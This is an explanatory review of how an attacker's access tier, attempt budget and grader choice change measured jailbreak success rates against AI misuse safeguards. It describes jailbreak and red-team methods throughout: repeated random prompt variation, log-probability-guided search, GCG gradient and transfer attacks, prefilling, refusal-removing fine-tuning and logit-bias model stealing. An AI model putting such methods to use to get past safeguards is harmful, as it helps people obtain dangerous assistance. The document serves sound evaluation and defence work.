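# How an Attacker's Level of Access Changes the Measured Strength of AI Misuse Safeguards

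## What safeguards, access tiers and attack success rates are

AI misuse safeguards are measures meant to stop an AI model from helping people do harm, for example by writing malware or planning an attack with a pathogen. Developers train some safeguards into the model, so that it declines certain requests, and place others around it, such as filters that check requests and answers. To measure how strong the safeguards are, researchers attack them and count how often the model gives a harmful answer. That count depends heavily on what the attacker can do. Some attackers can only type messages into a chat window, while others can write the first words of the model's answer, train the model further on their own examples, or download its parameters and edit them.

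OpenAI's gpt-oss shows how widely results can differ with an attacker's level of access. OpenAI released it in August 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and change its parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI tested the model on biology before release. The public version scored 0.0 on one test because it refused to answer. The team then trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Another training run, which added biology material and a web browser, raised the model's score on the same test above that of human experts.

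The zero is a good measure of what someone gets by typing questions into the unmodified gpt-oss, but a poor guide to what someone gets after retraining it. Nobody can prevent that retraining, because the model is open-weight. Wallace and colleagues say a key flaw of earlier open-weight releases was that developers reported refusal rates only for the version they released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise calls for tests of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. The retrained score isn't enough to judge safety on its own either, since a model that refuses nothing may still lack the knowledge to be dangerous. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's internal biology tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. That comparison contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

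### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which a model may split into "com", "put" and "ation". At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

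$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. A sampling algorithm picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the model scores tokens for the next position. Near temperature zero, the algorithm almost always picks the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures, the model can refuse a request one time and answer the same request the next.

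The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a request $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_t p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

Each token in a model's answer depends on the request and on all the tokens before it, so an attacker who can write the start of the answer influences everything after it.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which does not teach it to refuse requests. They then train it to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing. This raises the probability of the tokens that begin a refusal, but the knowledge behind a harmful answer can remain in the parameters, as it evidently did in gpt-oss.

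Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, works by the same mechanism. It adjusts the parameters to make the answers in the examples more probable, whatever those answers are. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model of the time. Training the model on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents. Before the training, 1.8% of 330 harmful instructions drew an answer with the worst possible harm score, and afterwards 88.8% did.

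*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, distinguishes model-level defences, which alter the model, from system-level defences, which add protection without changing it. Input and output filters, account monitoring and bans are all system-level defences. Providers often run filters alongside refusal training, so that one can catch what the other misses. But a system-level defence exists only where somebody runs it. A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, which is stored in its parameters, but does not come with the filters on the provider's servers.

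### The access tiers

An access tier is what a tester or attacker can see and change. Five of them cover most published attacks.

| Tier | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change | Safeguards still operating | Who has it in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The model's text | The messages | Refusal training and all of the provider's system-level safeguards | Anyone with an account |
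| Log-probabilities | The text, plus the logarithm of the probability of possible next tokens | The messages | The same as in chat | Customers of providers whose programming interface (API) returns them; anyone running an open-weight model |
| Prefilling | The model's text | The messages and the first words of the answer | Refusal training, filters and monitoring | Customers of providers that accept a partly written answer; anyone running an open-weight model |
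| Fine-tuning API | The text of the retrained model | The model's parameters, indirectly, through training examples | Whatever refusals survive the training, any screening of the examples, filters and monitoring | Customers of providers that sell the service |
| Full weights | Parameters, activations (the model's internal signals) and gradients (how each parameter affects a chosen objective) | Everything | Only what training built into the parameters, for as long as it survives | Anyone, for open-weight models; for closed ones, some of the developer's staff and whoever steals the weights |

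The last column changes with business decisions. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new users, according to a May 2026 update to its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). A company email that a customer posted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* gives existing active customers until 6 January 2027 to start training jobs. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

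The table's rows run strictly from less to more powerful access only at the two ends. One tier is strictly more powerful than another if its holder can do everything the other attacker can do, against no more safeguards. Full weights are strictly more powerful than every other tier on the same model, because the holder can compute log-probabilities, prefill answers and fine-tune by any method, with no provider watching. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds that such an attacker can also combine attacks and search over them freely, which API customers cannot do.

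The middle access tiers have no fixed order of strength. Whether fine-tuning access is stronger than prefilling depends on which safeguards the provider runs at each. Fine-tuning customers can change the model, unlike customers who can only prefill. But they may have to get their training examples past the provider's screening, and the provider may still filter the retrained model's answers. The fine-tuning service may offer neither log-probabilities nor prefilling. It may also fix most of the training procedure. Apart from the data, Qi and colleagues could set only the number of passes over their examples.

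Bucknall and Trager asked what access outside researchers need for safety work and sorted it into five categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and a "meta" category for things like training data and earlier snapshots of the model. These categories don't form a ladder, because a researcher can have one kind of access without another. Log-probabilities fall under sampling, and access to the full weights allows both inspecting and modifying the internals.

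*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) does use a ladder of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. It adds separate scales for the information an evaluator receives and the time allowed, and combines the three into access levels meant to clarify what "appropriate" access means in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Log-probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data both count as grey-box, though reading log-probabilities doesn't change the model and fine-tuning can remove its refusals. A "helpful-only" model, which never had harmlessness training, counts as black-box, and so does permission to switch off the filters. An evaluator with both sees only text but faces hardly any safeguards. How deeply an evaluator can see into a model is therefore separate from how many safeguards remain, and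 a test of misuse safeguards has to report the latter. Neither taxonomy lists prefilling as a separate form of access.

The time available limits what a tester can try at any tier. Charnock and colleagues note that under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, while the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

### What an attack success rate counts

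The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a response that the grader counts as harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common form of it, here slightly simplified:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

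Here $q_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's response to it on attempt $t$, and the grader $J$ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The bracket equals 1 if any of up to $K$ attempts succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the formula gives the share of goals an attacker reaches, not the share of attacks that work. The formula has no term for the access tier, which is implicit in how the tester produced the responses.

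A model's measured failure rate depends partly on which requests are tested, because answering a harmless question counts as a failure if the question is on the list. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts that models had complied with 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. Some of the prompts asked for information such as tips on using adult dating apps, and they judged that only one of the ten political prompts clearly violated OpenAI's policy. The same problem appears in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), where a model with 320 billion parameters refused 92% to 100% of the requests in six benchmarks but 51% in a seventh, which included many questions that were sensitive but not harmful.

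HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both from 2024, were attempts to improve on earlier test sets. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours and leaves out those that most people would request for innocent reasons. In a small check of how much a search engine already gives away, one author found answers on Google for half of a sample from AdvBench, an older and widely used set, and for none of a sample of HarmBench's "contextual" behaviours, which come with specific background material. StrongREJECT was introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse.) Its 313 prompts all have answers that a grader can check against facts, and the major providers' models of the day refused all of them. By comparison, 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts are about bomb-making.

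The **attack budget** is the limit on the attempts, time, money or computation a tester may use. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, ninety attempts raise that chance to about 60%, even though the attack itself is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, while another scored 31% with only one, so the figures can't show which method is better. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of responses and the arrangement of the search, an attack on the model Vicuna that had led another by 32 percentage points trailed it by 50.

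An attack's measured success rate depends on how the responses are graded. The crudest graders look for stock refusal phrases and count any response without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues ran attacks that translate requests into less common languages, and scored the results in three ways. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, a trained classifier 62.7%, and a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions 2.7%. Of the 50 final Vicuna responses they read, 31 merely translated the request back into English. Phrase matching can also count a refusal as a success, as it did in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* with soft refusals that used none of the expected phrases.

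StrongREJECT scores each response for how much it would help the attacker:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that complies but is nonsense. Souly and colleagues compared several graders with the median judgement of five human labellers on 1,361 responses. Phrase matching overstated harm by an average of 0.484 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.012 for the StrongREJECT rubric and 0.013 for HarmBench's classifier.

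Even a decent grader can mislead when the safeguards are strong. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take a grader that is right 90% of the time on both. If the true rate is 2%, the measured rate comes out at 11.6%, nearly six times too high. The error rates can also differ between attacks, since some attacks make a model produce rambling text that graders mistake for compliance. Two tiers that call for different kinds of attack could then seem to differ in safety when only the grader's mistakes differ.

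A response that does not refuse may still be harmless. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 responses to harmful requests for both refusal and harm. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 responses. In 92% of those disagreements, the response contained no explicit refusal but the harm grader rated it safe. The two measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model became safer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a small Llama model became more compliant during fine-tuning while its answers became less harmful.

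HarmBench and StrongREJECT handle this gap differently. HarmBench counts a response as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, so malware with broken code qualifies. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to keep a model's skill from affecting the measurement of its safeguards. StrongREJECT includes skill in its score because an attacker has no use for broken code. The choice matters most when an attack also damages the model's abilities, because HarmBench then records that the safeguard failed, while StrongREJECT's score shows how little the attacker gained.

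## Chat access: how results depend on attempts, time and skill

Attackers with only chat access might make one attempt or ten thousand, spend a minute or a whole day, and have years of practice or none. These differences can greatly change the measured success rate even when the model, its safeguards and the level of access stay the same. A claim that a model withstands attacks through chat therefore means little without a description of the testers' attempts, time and skill.

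### Asking again and again

The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ describes repeated tries at a single request. But a test set mixes requests with very different values of $p$, the chance of success per try, and its average doesn't climb the way a single request does. Suppose a model has $p = 0.001$ for half of the harmful requests in a test and $p = 0.1$ for the other half:

| Tries per request | Success on the hard half | Success on the easy half | Average |
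|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 65% | 33% |
| 100 | 9.5% | nearly 100% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 82% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 100% | nearly 100% |

A tester who tries each request once would report a success rate of about 5%, and one who tries each a hundred times would report about 55%. The second number can't be worked out from the first, because a model with $p = 0.0505$ for every request would also score about 5% on one try but over 99% on a hundred. The average also doesn't show which requests the model still refuses. After a hundred tries, the model has answered almost all of the easy half at least once but has refused about nine in ten of the hard requests every time, and it matters a great deal whether those hard requests are about pathogens or insults.

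*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies on repeated attempts. A program randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, keeping it readable, and sent it to the model. It repeated this until a grader flagged an answer as harmful or 10,000 versions had failed. The attacker needs to see only the model's text. The researchers tested 159 requests from HarmBench. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking once in plain wording succeeded for one request (0.6%), while the success rate was 41% with 100 altered versions and 78% with 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it was 50% with 100 versions, a run that cost $9, and 89% with 10,000. The researchers read every response that the grader flagged, though they counted partial answers as successes.

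Those models date from 2024, but the experiments also show why repetition works. At 500 tries, altered prompts succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as plain repetition on three of the text models. Plain repetition at temperature zero barely helped. When Hughes and colleagues resent a prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. So the attack mostly succeeds by chance, not by finding wordings that reliably defeat the refusal training. That is enough for someone who needs one answer, but someone who needs a long series of answers has to search again for each, unless they find a more dependable method. Combining methods also reduces the number of attempts needed. Adding a prompt full of example exchanges reduced the versions needed for 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

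Testers don't have to rerun the whole attack for every budget. If they store $M$ responses to a request and $k$ of them are successes, the chance that a random selection of $N$ includes at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

For example, if one of 100 stored responses is a success, a random selection of ten has a 10% chance of including it. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this formula and warns that it describes an attacker's chances only if the stored responses come from different attempts. For that, the prompts must vary, or the model or its defence must behave randomly. Sending the same prompt a thousand times to a model that always picks its most probable token amounts to little more than one attempt.

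Forecasting beyond the tries actually made is harder. Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly fit a power law,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each model. Using only the first 1,000 tries, they predicted text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although they underestimated the models that ended up with the highest success rates. That would let a tester with a small budget estimate what a richer attacker could do. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. For any one request, the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially, and something close to a power law can appear when researchers average over requests with widely spread success rates. The table above is a crude version of this: growth slows after ten tries because the easy requests run out. The shape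 of the curve thus depends partly on the mix of requests, and a forecast fitted to one test set need not hold for another.

### Conversation and human skill

Best-of-N takes patience but no skill. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead used experienced people to attack four defended versions of a small Llama 3 model. Most of them had tested at least three leading models before release. Up to three people independently tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request. They could hold a conversation with the model and choose among three temperatures, but they couldn't see probabilities or write the start of an answer.

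The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the four versions and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. The human testers' success rate was still 20 to 65 percentage points higher. Against the fourth, a commercial system called Cygnet, the human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, whereas its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

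Two of the six automated attacks used the model's weights and gradients. They had far more access than the people did but were much less successful. An access tier limits what an attacker can do, but a particular attack may use that access badly. A low score from a weak attack at a high tier is therefore weak evidence of how a skilled attacker would do with less access.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of human and automated attacks changes several things at once. The human attacks used conversations instead of single messages, and half-hours of paid labour instead of computation at default settings. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, which suggests that conversation helped, but no testers were limited to one message for comparison. Human testing also cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might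 give different results.

Skill at jailbreaking did not make up for a lack of subject knowledge. In a further experiment, the testers tried to get answers to 43 questions about hazardous biology from a model whose training was meant to remove that knowledge. They had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled within the 30-minute limit, so Li and colleagues lifted it and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined, but lower than their own rate against any of the HarmBench defences.

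In more recent tests by Cisco, which sells AI security products, conversation didn't raise the measured success rate for every model. Across 15 models, single-message attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 8% and 88%. The rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell for three Amazon Nova models. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also stop after one message, so having that option can't make a model safer. More likely, the multi-turn attacks were poorly suited to the Nova models. Results also varied with model settings, and multi-turn success against Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on.

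### Attacks fitted to the defence

Developers of a new defence often test it against a fixed list of prompts that worked on older models, or against a general-purpose attack run with a small budget. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences adaptively, adjusting the attack to how each one worked. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

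The defences fell into four groups. Some added instructions to the model's prompt, and some trained the model on examples of attacks. Others put a separate detector beside the model, or planted a secret check that an attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Against them the researchers used four kinds of attack:

- gradient methods, which calculate how changes to the prompt would affect the answer;
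- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on the scores its prompts receive;
- evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising prompts;
- human testers, more than 500 of whom entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

In earlier reported results, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against the same model, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, a detector. Its success rate against another defence, MELON, rose from 76% to 95% when the researchers supplied details of how MELON worked.

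Ten of the 12 defences were tested on prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material that a model reads so that it acts against its own user. The other two were tested on a different problem, users asking for harmful help, and did no better. Reinforcement learning attacks reached success rates of 98% against one and 100% against the other. But in both cases the attack's score included the probability the model assigned to a target answer, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. Nasr and colleagues therefore give strong evidence against testing with fixed prompts, but weaker evidence about what someone limited to chat could have done to those two defences.

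One of the two was circuit breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal signals when they turn towards harmful content. It also appears in both of the 2024 studies, always with HarmBench requests:

| Attack on circuit breakers | What the attacker saw | Attack budget per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six automated attacks combined (Li and colleagues) | Text for four of them, weights and gradients for two | Default settings | 8.3% |
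| Human testers (Li and colleagues) | Text | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | 51.7% |
| Best-of-N (Hughes and colleagues) | Text | 10,000 altered prompts | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning (Nasr and colleagues) | Text and the probability of a target answer | 32 sessions of five attempts | 100% |

The studies use different request sets and grading, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. But the increase from 8% to about 52% is large, and it came from attackers who saw only text.

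In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, at least one person succeeded in every one of the 29 scenarios that people and the search attack both tried. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. This compares a single run of a program with the combined attempts of many people. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios alone, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Most individual submissions failed. In one scenario, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions got past GPT-5 Mini when it was protected by one of the prompt-based defences. These are percentages of submissions, whereas the crowd's 100% is the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded.

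### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

Nasr and colleagues ignored how much effort an attack took, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. If nearly every defence can be, the effort needed is a more useful way to tell good safeguards from bad ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, measures that effort in expert time. The institute's testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so that an attacker doesn't have to find a new method for each request. By then, they had found one for every system they had tested.

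The report compares how long an expert took to find an attack that made each of two leading models, released six months apart, comply with biological misuse requests at a high rate. The first model took 10 minutes and the second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. A high compliance rate doesn't show that the answers are accurate or that a novice could use them. The UK AI Security Institute also expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

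The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack had to be new. Part of the fortyfold difference therefore reflects whether a published method still worked. If someone published the new jailbreak and the developer didn't fix it, the next attacker might need only minutes.

The two models don't represent the whole field either. Among recent systems, the UK AI Security Institute found some that could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks and others that took specialists many hours. Within the same model, jailbreaks for requests outside biology were often much easier to find, partly because developers build some monitoring for only one kind of misuse. Even within a domain, some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained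 only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defences.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with safeguards that the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as the company's strongest so far. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the Institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the testers could not verify the final version. The six hours for cyber misuse and the seven for biology don't form a trend, because the models and domains differ.

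Money is another way to measure effort. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, testers assembled jailbreaks from 67 known techniques and tried them on four leading models in July 2026. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains. Of 1,000 random combinations of techniques, 6.3% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 1.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so finding one cost about $58 on average for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of 500 combinations chosen by experts, 77% were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini. The same domains were easy for random search and for experts, so expertise mostly made attacks on the same weak spots more effective.

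Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one would cost at least $14,000. This is a statistical lower bound for this search method, and a different method could cost less. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, the approach that was so effective against the 12 published defences. However, their combinations could include system prompts, invented earlier turns and tool definitions, which programmers can supply but ordinary chat users mostly can't.

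Results for GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of test can matter. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, including cyber, although the Institute's testers had developed one in six hours. OpenAI's updates may have fixed the vulnerability between the two tests. Or a fixed library of known techniques may not include what an expert can invent in a few hours.

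## Log-probabilities: giving the attacker a score to optimise

An attacker who sees only text learns little from a refusal, because a prompt that almost worked can get the same response as one that had no chance. Log-probabilities show how close each prompt came, so the attacker can keep the changes that helped and build on them, whereas someone using chat mostly has to guess again. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which is about defending neural networks in general, calls attacks that use this kind of feedback score-based, as opposed to decision-based.

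The attacker picks an opening $t = (t_1, \dots, t_m)$ that a compliant answer might have, and looks for extra text $s$ that makes this opening as likely as possible after the request $x$:

$$\max_s \; \log p(t \mid x, s) = \max_s \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid x, s, t_{<i})$$

The opening makes a good target because a model that has begun to comply usually carries on. A simple search changes a few tokens of $s$ at random, asks the model for the new score, and keeps the change only if the score went up. Here is an invented example, with the model at temperature zero:

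| Version of the prompt | Probability of the compliant opening | Log-probability | Kept? | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0001 | −9.2 | | Refusal |
| Change 1 | 0.00005 | −9.9 | No | Refusal |
| Change 2 | 0.0008 | −7.1 | Yes | Refusal |
| Change 3 | 0.02 | −3.9 | Yes | Refusal |
| Change 4 | 0.01 | −4.6 | No | Refusal |
| Change 5 | 0.55 | −0.6 | Yes | Compliant opening |

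By change 3, the compliant opening is 200 times as likely as at the start, but someone reading only the text would have seen four identical refusals. Real searches can take thousands of changes.

The score only approximates what the attacker wants. If the attacker optimises for a single agreeable word, the search may find text that makes the model ignore the harmful request and do something else. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, avoided this by targeting a longer response opening that repeated the request.

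### Gradients and borrowed prompts

Zou and colleagues searched on open-weight models, so they had more than scores to work with. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients and use them to predict how each possible token change would affect the objective. This greatly reduces guessing, because with 20 added tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 possible single-token changes at every step. Their gradient method, GCG, shortlists the most promising changes, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best.

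GCG found one piece of added text that made Vicuna, a small open model, comply with 98 of 100 requests not used in the search. The figure for a small Llama 2 model was 84.

Nobody outside the provider can compute gradients for a closed model. But an attacker can run the search on an open model and then try the resulting prompt on the closed one, which is called a transfer attack. It needs only chat access to the target. Zou and colleagues tried several such prompts on 388 requests and counted a success if any of them worked:

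| Closed model | Plain request | Transferred prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The spread is very wide. Zou and colleagues suggest one reason is that Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it may share weaknesses with OpenAI's models. A longer search kept improving the score on the open models, but after about halfway the success rate on the closed models started to fall, apparently because the prompt was becoming too specialised to the open models. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) describes a newer method that runs many short searches on the open model and uses measures besides the score to choose which to continue.

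### The 2024 tests on leading models

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, showed how much an attacker could do with scores but no gradients. They wrote a prompt template by hand, then used random search to improve the text at its end, with up to 10,000 changes per run and up to ten restarts. For difficult requests, they often started the search from text that had worked on an easier one. They tested 50 requests from AdvBench and counted a response as a success only if GPT-4 graded it 10 out of 10.

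| Target | Template alone | Full attack | What the full attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, three sizes | 0% | 100% | Log-probabilities |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 0% | 100% | Log-probabilities |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 100% | Log-probabilities |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | Text only |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% | Log-probabilities |
| GPT-4o | 0%, or 72% with a custom template | 100% | Log-probabilities |
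| Claude 2.0, 3 Haiku, 3 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet | | 96% to 100% | Text only, with a prompt found on GPT-4 |
| Claude 2.1 and 3 Opus | | 0% | Text only, with a prompt found on GPT-4 |

The method differed by provider because the providers offered different controls. OpenAI had returned log-probabilities since December 2023, but only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. This limit mattered little because the template could usually bring the token the attacker wanted into the top 20. Noise was a bigger problem. The same query gave different scores each time, even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the search sometimes kept a change that hadn't helped.

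Anthropic offered no log-probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues borrowed prompts from GPT-4. Anthropic did let customers write the start of the answer, however, and with that control the measured success rate was 100% on every Claude model, including the two that had resisted the borrowed prompts. (For Claude 2.1, the grader produced a number of false positives.)

The gap between the template and the full attack doesn't isolate the value of log-probabilities, because the full attack also made far more attempts. The experiment didn't include a text-only attacker with the same number of queries. For GPT-4o, Andriushchenko and colleagues had also used log-probabilities while writing the custom template, so the 72% was not achieved with chat access alone. Best-of-N, which did use only text, came fairly close to the full attack on GPT-4o, though on different requests and with a different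 grader.

Here too, more access did not guarantee a better attack. On the same 50 requests, GCG with full gradients succeeded on 54% against the smallest Llama 2 model, while random search using only scores succeeded on 100%. Success also depended heavily on fitting the attack to the target. Against R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, the usual template plus search succeeded on 12% of requests, while a different template that showed the model an example of compliance succeeded on 90% before any search.

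Comparing these rates with those of Zou and colleagues is risky because the grading differs. Zou and colleagues graded responses automatically by matching phrases, and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows their method. Requiring a score of 10 out of 10 from GPT-4 is a stricter test, although Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that even a response with that score may be of no real use to an attacker.

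### How providers closed the tier

OpenAI set shutdown dates in September and October 2026 for the three GPT versions in the table, according to its API reference page, *Create chat completion*. The same search can't simply be rerun on OpenAI's best models, because they no longer return log-probabilities.

Some of the early restrictions followed research on a different problem, stealing information about the model itself. A language model's last layer turns an internal state of $h$ numbers into a score for each of $l$ tokens. Because $l$ is much larger than $h$, every list of scores the model can produce lies in a space of only $h$ dimensions. Once an attacker has collected more than $h$ lists, each new one is a linear combination of earlier ones, so the attacker can find $h$ by seeing when this starts. The attacker can also use the lists to recover the last layer's parameters, up to an unknown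 linear transformation.

No provider returned complete score lists, but some let customers add a chosen amount $B$ to any token's score, a control called logit bias. This could push an unlikely token into the short list of log-probabilities that the API did return. With $y_i$ and $y_R$ the returned log-probabilities of that token and of a reference token, the difference between their original scores is

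$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) repeated this across the vocabulary to extract the last layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently used the same weakness to estimate the internal width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096 (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*). One layer isn't enough to copy a model or remove its refusals, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of their attack. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs in response to it. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities its API returned, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this also disabled two earlier score-guided jailbreaking methods.

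The restrictions have since gone much further:

- **OpenAI:** OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability and temperature settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without it, and the rule doesn't cover them in that mode. For the GPT-5 generation, customers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that support varied from model to model and sometimes from week to week.
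- **Google:** Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform. Customers later reported an error saying that Gemini 3 and 3.1 didn't support them, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, and another found them missing from Gemini 3.6 Flash, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. Google had also rationed them: in *Get logprobs at output token level*, a customer using Gemini 1.5 Flash hit a daily limit after three calls.
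- **Anthropic:** The documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature and related sampling settings, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says that requests containing them return an error.

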